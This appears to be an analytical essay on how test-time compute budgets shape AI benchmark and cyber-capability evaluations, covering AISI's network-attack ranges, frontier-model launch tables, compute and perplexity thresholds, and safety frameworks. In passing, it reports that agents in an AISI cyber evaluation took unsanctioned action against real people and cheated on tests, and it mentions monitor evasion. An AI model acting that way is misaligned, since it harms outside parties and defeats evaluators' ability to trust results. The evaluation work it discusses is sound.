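An evaluator can also work backwards from a run of failures to a minimum cost per success. If the true success rate were 26%, ten attempts in a row would still fail about 5% of the time. Ten failures at $80 each are therefore consistent with a cost per success of only about $310. As a rule of thumb, an evaluator who wants 95% confidence that a success costs more than some amount has to spend three times that amount on attempts and see them all fail. Ruling out success at $10 million by repetition alone would take $30 million.

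No evaluator will do that for each task, so evaluators have to estimate what states could do by projecting from the results they have or by working out why the model fails. For example, if the model never finds the first weakness in its recorded runs, many more short attempts may not help. If it reaches the last step and then makes a careless mistake, one of the next hundred attempts will probably succeed.

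### The Gemini 3 Deep Think dispute

Brown had made his argument about safety frameworks before the essay, in a dispute over Deep Think, a mode of Google's Gemini models that uses much more test-time compute than the ordinary version. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a preview of the first Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45.1%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The preview cost 100 times as much to run.

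Early in 2026 Google upgraded Deep Think. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports that the new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, and reached a rating of 3455 on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Google published no separate model card with the upgrade. A model card describes a model's limitations, its safety performance and its developer's safeguards against misuse. Critics complained that Google had released one of the most capable systems in the world without any safety information.

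Precedent supported them. Google had published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) for an earlier version of the same mode, so it had already treated a high-compute setting as a product that needed its own documentation.

Brown replied that the critics were missing the real problem, which was that laboratories and safety organisations had not adapted to a world in which intelligence depends on test-time compute. He argued that anyone willing to build a scaffold that used even more compute than Deep Think could already get capabilities far beyond it. If so, a card for Deep Think would have described performance at only one level of compute, and outsiders could have gone well above that level.

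Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* describes the upgraded mode as built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released to the public only after the upgrade. Some observers had assumed at the time that the upgrade was the existing Gemini 3 model with a better scaffold. If they had been right, Brown's reply would have been very strong, because outsiders already had access to Gemini 3.

The ARC-AGI-2 scores suggest how much the newer model mattered. The first Deep Think gained 14 points over Gemini 3 Pro for 100 times the cost, or 7 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 45.1% to 84.6% would have multiplied the cost by another 440,000. That is a crude estimate because it extends a straight line so far, and a better scaffold might have needed far less. But outsiders probably couldn't have matched the upgrade at an acceptable cost by running Gemini 3 Pro for longer, though they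 might have done so with another company's model.

Brown was right about the wider problem, but that doesn't excuse the missing card. A determined attacker may be able to build a scaffold, but a product gives the same ability to people who can't. The most expensive setting a developer sells is the easiest budget to justify in a safety test, because users can clearly reach it and the developer already has the system running. Testing at that setting sets a minimum, though it would not satisfy Brown, since it leaves out everyone who builds something larger.

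### Who could spend $10 million?

Few attackers have $10 million to spend on a single operation, and those that do could hire experts instead. At an assumed $150 an hour, $10 million pays for about 67,000 hours of expert work, or 33 people for a year. A government that can hire such a team gains from a model only if the model is better or faster, or does something the team can't. A safety test at $10 million should therefore compare the model with what people could do for the same money, as METR's expenditure horizon does for research.

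That comparison is much less reassuring at lower budgets. AISI estimates that its 32-step network attack would take an expert 20 hours, which would cost $3,000 at the same rate. AISI limited spending to $80 per attempt. A budget equal to the expert's cost would be almost 40 times as large, and many criminal groups could afford it.

Someone might also reply to Brown that a provider would notice heavy use. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, $10 million buys 200 billion tokens, more than OpenAI's agents wrote to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. A single customer who used that many tokens for hacking would stand out, though an attacker could spread the work over 1,000 accounts that spend $10,000 each. Providers also restrict what customers can do. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards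 on high-risk cybersecurity help and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users, whom it also monitors.

These measures reduce the danger, but they don't show whether a model has a dangerous capability. Monitoring is one of the safeguards a laboratory might put in place when a model crosses a threshold, so it would be circular to use monitoring as a reason not to test whether the model has crossed that threshold.

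No provider can watch people who run a model on their own computers. AISI found in mid-2026 that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5 on the 32-step network attack, a gap of about seven months. The open models also cost a fraction as much to run. AISI may have slightly underestimated their abilities because it had not tuned its tests for them.

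A developer that releases weights can't withdraw them or add monitoring, so it has to consider how much future users might spend. Test budgets should be larger for open-weight models than for models that a company runs on its own servers. Larger budgets may be hard to enforce, because the companies that publish weights often have less money for testing.

### Would every model fail at $10 million?

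If more money always improves performance, every capable model will cross the threshold at a high enough budget. The frameworks would then treat them all alike, and a developer would learn nothing from the test.

If the performance curves of the invented models A and B stayed straight on a logarithmic axis, A would reach 100% for about $6,300 and B for about $3.2 million. A test at $10 million would put both models in the same category, although an ordinary criminal could afford to reach 100% only with A.

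The objection applies to testing only whether a model passes at $10 million, not to measuring the cost at which it crosses the threshold, which is $6,300 for A and $3.2 million for B. A framework could set different safeguards for different costs. It might require strict limits on access if a dangerous task costs $100, but only protection of the weights against theft by foreign governments if the task costs $5 million, since few others could afford to use them for it.

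Real models also differ in ways that a larger budget won't change. Many older models levelled off early in AISI's cyber tests, and some tasks leave a model with nothing useful to do after its first attempt. A budget of $10 million would push every model over the threshold only on tasks where all of them keep improving, and evaluators don't yet know how many dangerous tasks are like that.

### From $1 million to $100

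An attack that costs $1 million today may cost $100 soon, which is perhaps the best reason to run expensive tests. They are useful as an early warning even if no attacker can afford the attack yet. A developer that learns about a capability while it still costs $1 million has time to build safeguards, and the owners of vulnerable systems have time to repair them.

The time they have depends on how fast costs fall. A drop from $1 million to $100 is a factor of 10,000. Brown guessed on No Priors that the cost of disproving the Erdős unit distance conjecture falls by a factor of 10 to 100 with each new model, and said that OpenAI releases one every two or three months. At that rate, the drop would take two to four releases, or four months to a year. At the slower rate Artificial Analysis estimates, a factor of 10 to 100 in 6 to 18 months, it would take one to six years.

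Even six years is short compared with the life of much industrial equipment, and four months is too short for most organisations to act. The early-warning argument is therefore strongest if costs fall at a moderate pace. If they fall as quickly as Brown suggests, an expensive test comes only two to four releases before the attack becomes cheap, and that may happen before anyone has acted on the warning.

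An expensive test can also fail to give a warning, because its scaffold may be poor or a new model may do something that the old one could not do at any budget. Long runs carry risks too. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it later tightened the security of its tests. It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a run lasts for weeks, the agent has more time to cheat or take unsanctioned action, and someone has to read a much longer record to check that a success was genuine.

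### AISI's December result: money or a better model?

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, the hardest of its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has stronger security controls than the earlier 32-step network and, unlike that network, no deliberately planted way in. The table combines the outcomes with median costs and times from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), which took them from AISI's results.

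| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the versions the public can use. No staff defended the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

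Sol failed every time, while its successors, the two Astra models, succeeded in every completed run. This looks like the effect of a better model, and other tests also suggest this. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks, rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 had scored 26%. On a separate set of challenges involving real software and hardware, success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy tasks and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

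AISI nevertheless adds that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. To find out, it would have to run Sol with a much larger budget. If Sol succeeded for $5,000, the models would differ only in how much success costs, and Sol would have had a dangerous capability that OpenAI's High rating did not reflect. If Sol still failed at $100,000, the models would differ in ability at any price that matters for most attackers.

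In an older AISI experiment on the 32-step network, 18 months of model progress improved performance far more than a tenfold larger token budget did. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. At a fixed 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Even if every tenfold increase in tokens had improved its performance by another 59%, GPT-4o would have needed about 6,000 times as many tokens to match Opus 4.6.

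The budget still determines whether evaluators notice what a model can do. Had AISI followed the old rule of thumb and stopped each Zero Energy run at $100, at least six of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs would have failed, and GPT-6 Astra might not have succeeded at all. Even with a $400 limit, at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 runs would have failed.

No attacker would need anything close to $10 million for this result. An evaluator who multiplied the usual budget by five or ten would have learned what mattered about these two models. The larger sum is relevant to what the models might do against networks with active defenders. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as Thesis9 reports, because success on one network doesn't show how much further the models can go.

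Prices may be falling much more slowly than Brown guessed, although one pair of models on one network is weak evidence for a trend. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was 2.6 times lower than GPT-6 Astra's, almost entirely because its runs were shorter, since both models spent between $10 and $11 an hour. If each release cut costs by the same factor, $1 million would fall to $100 after about ten releases, or around two years at OpenAI's pace.

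### Thresholds based on training compute

Some rules initially sort models by the amount of computation used to train them instead of by capability tests. For example, the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A regulator can check such a limit before anyone has used the model, without choosing a test budget.

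The weakness is that test-time compute can partly replace training. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, starts from the two o1 plots, which show accuracy rising with training compute and with test-time compute. Ord considers what happens to AI governance if developers move from ever-larger training runs to using more compute on each task.

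Suppose each tenfold cut in a model's training compute means it needs 25 times as much test-time compute to do the same task. If a model just above a legal limit on training compute can carry out a dangerous task for $100, models below the limit could do it too, for $2,500 with a tenth of the training compute and $62,500 with a hundredth.

Making up for less training with more test-time compute is very expensive for a company that answers millions of questions a day, because it pays the extra cost on every answer. An attacker pays only for the tasks that matter. Training limits therefore protect better against dangers that need a model to run cheaply and in bulk, such as mass fraud, than against a single expensive attack. But once a small model reaches its plateau, more test-time compute can't make up for its lack of training, so a limit on training compute still excludes some capabilities.

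### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It comes from the model's loss on text that it has not seen in training:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

perplexity = e^loss

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

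Pachocki published OpenAI's results since GPT-3.5. He suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and stay within them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Mowshowitz collected the reactions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and limit. A colleague considered it better than training compute, because developers have made much of their recent progress by using compute more efficiently. Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on perplexity accounts for that progress.

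Perplexity is attractive for Brown's purposes because a model has one value on a given set of text, so testers don't have to choose a test-time compute budget. But they avoid that choice because the measurement involves no extended reasoning. They score the model's predictions after the first stage of its training, before reinforcement learning has taught it to use a long chain of thought.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. Loss doesn't include the gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change the number by training the model or formatting the test differently. And a limit on loss would push developers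 towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous route.

Kaplan supported the first point by comparing loss with AECI, an index of what finished models can do.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would not have distinguished o1 from GPT-4o, although o1 made test-time compute important. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four and would have reached a limit first, but it scores 12 points below o3 on the index. The effect is smaller in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

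These comparisons don't separate reinforcement learning from test-time compute, because o1 has more of both than GPT-4o. The distinction hardly matters for a limit, because loss doesn't capture the gains from either. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's own perplexity chart also shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. The chart does show a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, so perplexity may be more informative about the latest models than about those of 2024 and 2025. But Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen text to test on.

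Comparing companies is harder still, because each measures loss with its own code. According to Kaplan, this means only the slopes of the two companies' curves can be compared, not the values. A common limit would therefore require a shared test.

Kaplan proposes that laboratories track several measurements together, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Loss can't replace these measurements, but unlike perplexity, they all require choosing a test-time compute budget. A model's score for general capability or for evading a monitor can depend on how long it may think, so laboratories that agreed on limits for these measurements would also have to agree on a budget.

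## Who now reports compute with scores

OpenAI published performance curves for its next model a month after Brown's essay, but it also kept the benchmark grid. Several evaluators were already reporting compute with their scores before the essay.

### OpenAI's launches after the essay

| Document (2026) | Scores in tables | Information about compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 launch, July | One per benchmark, with no effort level | Charts against output tokens, time and cost |
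| GPT-5.6 system card, July | One per model for health and prompt injection | Curves across effort levels |
| GPT-6 Astra launch, September | The highest at any effort level | Minutes per task on one benchmark, some limits in footnotes |
| GPT-6.2 launch, November | – | Relative costs on several benchmarks |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the clearest commitment to report a curve across levels of reasoning effort instead of a single score. OpenAI also varied the attacker's budget when it tested the models against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). But the card's tables for health questions and for prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text the model reads) give single scores with no effort level.

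OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-5.6* (2026), includes one comparison of the kind Brown wanted. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on vulnerable software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 47.9% with a comparable number of output tokens. In a guide for developers, OpenAI reports that Sol at low effort beat GPT-5.5 at high effort on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, using the same scaffold. This comparison is less exact because an effort level doesn't specify how many tokens a model used.

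OpenAI says it reports the curves because they give a fuller picture of what a model can do and how much effort it takes. Brown works there and may have influenced the decision. But the company had already plotted o1's accuracy against compute in 2024, and the timing alone doesn't show that the essay changed anything.

### Different budgets in the same row

The GPT-5.6 announcement ends with 39 rows of benchmark scores and no column for effort or budget. One row has the fault Brown described. On ExploitGym, where agents turn real vulnerabilities into working attacks, OpenAI reports a best pass rate of 24.9% for Sol and 15.1% for GPT-5.5 with a two-hour limit. With six hours, Sol reached 33.7%. The table lists 33.7% for Sol beside 15.1% for GPT-5.5, so it apparently compares a six-hour score with a two-hour one, which increases Sol's lead from 9.8 points to 18.6.

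OpenAI ran the test on an early version of its service that produces text faster than the public one, so the models could do more than they could for a customer in the same number of hours.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI instead listed each model's highest score at any effort level. On ARC-AGI-3, the 99.9% in the table matches what ARC Prize measured at high effort with OpenAI's scaffold, while the higher max setting scored 98.6%. Listing the highest score also inflates results through luck. If six effort levels are equally good and each score has a random error of about one point, the highest of the six will be about 1.3 points too high on average.

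The new rule may also explain why a rival's score changed. In July, OpenAI reported a score of 40.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam and noted that the model had used a setting called adaptive reasoning. In September, it listed the same model at 48.7%. Sol's score was 53.6% both times, so its lead shrank from 13.1 points to 4.9. The change could also have come from a different way of handling questions that Fable refused, and the tables don't give enough detail to tell which explanation is right.

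Another hidden limit affected a version of ExploitBench that OpenAI built from 20 recent vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%. The table lists only these scores, but OpenAI explains in a footnote that the benchmark's 300-turn limit lowered Sol's score, and that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. With that score, Astra's advantage is closer to threefold than sevenfold.

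### Scores with relative costs

In November, OpenAI reported many of its GPT-6.2 scores with costs. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost, and beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at 5% of the cost.

These figures are more informative than scores alone, but each describes a single pair of settings. Only a curve would show whether Fable 5.2 could have scored almost as well at a lower effort level for much less money.

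Relative costs also mix the effects of a better model and a price cut. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasises that the new models use fewer output tokens, but OpenAI also cut Astra's prices by 20% for input and output, and by 60% for cached input. If none of the bill was for cached input, cutting the cost to a third means the model used at least 58% fewer tokens. If all of it was, the reduction could be as small as 17%. The true figure lies between the two, and OpenAI could settle it by publishing the token counts.

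On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark from the AI company Cognition, GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. Sol's price for every kind of token is a quarter of Astra's, so Sol probably used around 20% fewer tokens.

### Anthropic's and Google's models on outside charts

A laboratory that publishes compute curves for its own models may lack the data to draw them for competitors' models. In the GPT-5.6 charts, OpenAI drew any model with no reported token count, time or cost as a horizontal dotted line, which shows the model's score but not how much compute it needed.

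Independent testers can supply the missing numbers. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covers the newest models from all three companies. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, GPT-6.2 Astra is second, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is third with 60 points. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have models on the Pareto frontier of the cost chart. The chart therefore shows, as a table of scores would not, that some other model does at least as well as Gemini 4 Carbon without costing more.

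The same tests include a case much like GPT-5.5's. On Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, GPT-6.2 Astra at max effort did no better than GPT-6 Astra, so it would appear to have made no progress in a benchmark grid. But several of GPT-6.2 Astra's effort levels are on the cost frontier because it does the work more cheaply.

To compare scores, a reader needs the version of the benchmark as well as the compute. In its September launch table, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 61.2 points on the Intelligence Index and GPT-5.6 Sol 60.9, a lead of 0.3. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a six-point lead that month, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 53 at $3.26 per task. Its model page for GPT-6 Astra gives 57 points and $6.24 per task. Artificial Analysis had probably changed the tests in the index, since OpenAI's table cites an older version.

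### Evaluators who started earlier

| Evaluator | Before the essay | After the essay |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | Scores against cost per puzzle | Scores against cost, at each effort level |
| Artificial Analysis | Index scores and costs at several effort levels | Cost, time and tokens for each task |
| AISI | Hacking results at different token budgets | Curves for public benchmarks as well |
| METR | Time horizons with a fixed token limit | The expenditure horizon, which compares agents with people across budgets |

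AISI's work began before the essay. In March 2026 it published evidence that modest token limits understate what models can do in cybersecurity. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. For each budget, it reports how reliably a model succeeds and how hard a task the model can solve, so that readers can tell a weak model from one that ran out of tokens. AISI says "leading providers" are adopting similar reporting practices, but doesn't name them.

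METR proposed the expenditure horizon in July, after Brown's essay. It ran long experiments on a question close to his, but the later date is not evidence that he prompted them. Epoch AI's leaderboard uses Brown's other option, a fixed budget for each attempt.

### Why the grid persists

Brown said on No Priors that labs are stuck in a "bad equilibrium". When he told researchers that benchmark charts should have an axis for tokens, cost or time, they agreed but said people expect the grid. People expect it because every lab publishes one. He wrote the essay partly because he hoped that saying this openly would help labs change together.

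His explanation accounts better for why the grid survives than for why curves are missing. A laboratory can publish both, as OpenAI did in July. The harder problem is that a curve is much more useful when competitors publish theirs. Until they do, a developer that tests its models at ten budgets can compare the results only with dotted lines.

A less charitable explanation is that laboratories prefer numbers that hide cost. OpenAI's recent launches give this some support. OpenAI mentioned lower costs near the top of its GPT-5.6 announcement and again when it announced GPT-6.2. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra, released between the two, cost about 60% more per task than GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort. In the text of the Astra announcement, OpenAI compared the models' speed and token use but not their cost per task.

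OpenAI published Astra's prices and anyone could look up the independent result, so "hiding" is too strong a word, but the company seems to have chosen the most flattering unit each time. It had similarly emphasised that GPT-5.6's ultra setting gave better results in less time, while acknowledging the higher token use. Brown's proposal allows this because it accepts tokens, money or time. A laboratory would have less freedom to choose if it reported the same unit at every launch, or all three.

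Nikil Ravi sees a different obstacle, the lack of benchmarks that stay unsolved however much compute models use. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Once models reach the top of a benchmark, their curves can show only which one used less compute to get there. Testing with more compute also brings models to the top sooner, so Brown's reform makes the shortage worse.

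Some benchmarks remain unsolved, though. GPT-6 Astra solved 42.4% of ExploitGym even after OpenAI removed the time limit, and 57.9% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0. It scored 39.0% on the newer version of ExploitBench, which suggests that new tasks can restore some difficulty, though OpenAI warns that some of the 20 vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. Nobody can show that a benchmark will stay unsolved at every budget, but to compare today's models, it only needs to be unsolved at the budgets people use. Curves can also separate models on an easier benchmark if testers include budgets small enough that some models fail.

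### What it costs to produce a curve

The cost of a curve depends on how testers produce it. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at six effort levels with two scaffolds, and the 12 runs cost about $358,500. The two runs at max effort accounted for $43,400 of that, so the full set cost about eight times as much as a single max-effort score for each scaffold.

That is an extreme case, because the lower effort levels on ARC-AGI-3 often cost more than the higher ones. Artificial Analysis' whole index is much cheaper to run. GPT-6 Astra wrote 54.3 million tokens on it at max effort, which would cost about $2,700 at OpenAI's prices, excluding input. A small organisation could probably afford to run the index at several effort levels.

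Varying a token limit can be cheaper than varying an effort level. AISI's researchers recorded the score at many points along the same long run, which cost no more than running the model once at the largest token budget. However, the model could not plan for the smaller budgets. An evaluator with little money can still publish the part of the curve it can afford.

Most customers may need the low-budget part of the curve. Brown said on the No Priors podcast that waiting a week for an answer is impractical for most work and that people do best when they can go back and forth with a model quickly. A small evaluator with budgets of a few dollars could serve those users well, but not a government that wants to know what an attacker could do with a month of computing.

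Laboratories can't finish the longest runs by launch day, however much they spend. According to Brown, it takes two or three months to push a new model to its limits, and by then OpenAI has usually released another. His example was /goal, a command that lets an agent keep working towards an objective. Some of the first runs took more than a week, so people didn't realise how important the command was until a week after its release. A laboratory could add the results for the highest compute levels to its curve later, but reviewers and buyers would have made up their minds by then.

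Curves also take up more room than a table. Replacing all 39 rows of scores in the GPT-5.6 announcement would take 39 charts, or 117 if OpenAI showed tokens, time and cost separately. A row holds up to nine scores, so some charts would have nine lines.

Brown's smaller request, one extra column for the budget, avoids this only if every model in the row had the same limit. Otherwise each score needs its own compute figure. A table can hold that much, as OpenAI's system card shows. It gives three numbers per model for the health benchmarks: the raw score, the average answer length, and a score adjusted for length. OpenAI adjusts for length because longer answers have more chances to satisfy the grading checklist.

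OpenAI's adjustment for answer length reversed the order of two models on the original HealthBench. GPT-5.1 had a higher raw score than GPT-5.6 Sol, 64.2 to 55.6, but its answers were more than twice as long. After the adjustment, Sol led 57.0 to 50.9. OpenAI adjusts only for the length of the final answer, so a model loses no points for a long hidden chain of thought.
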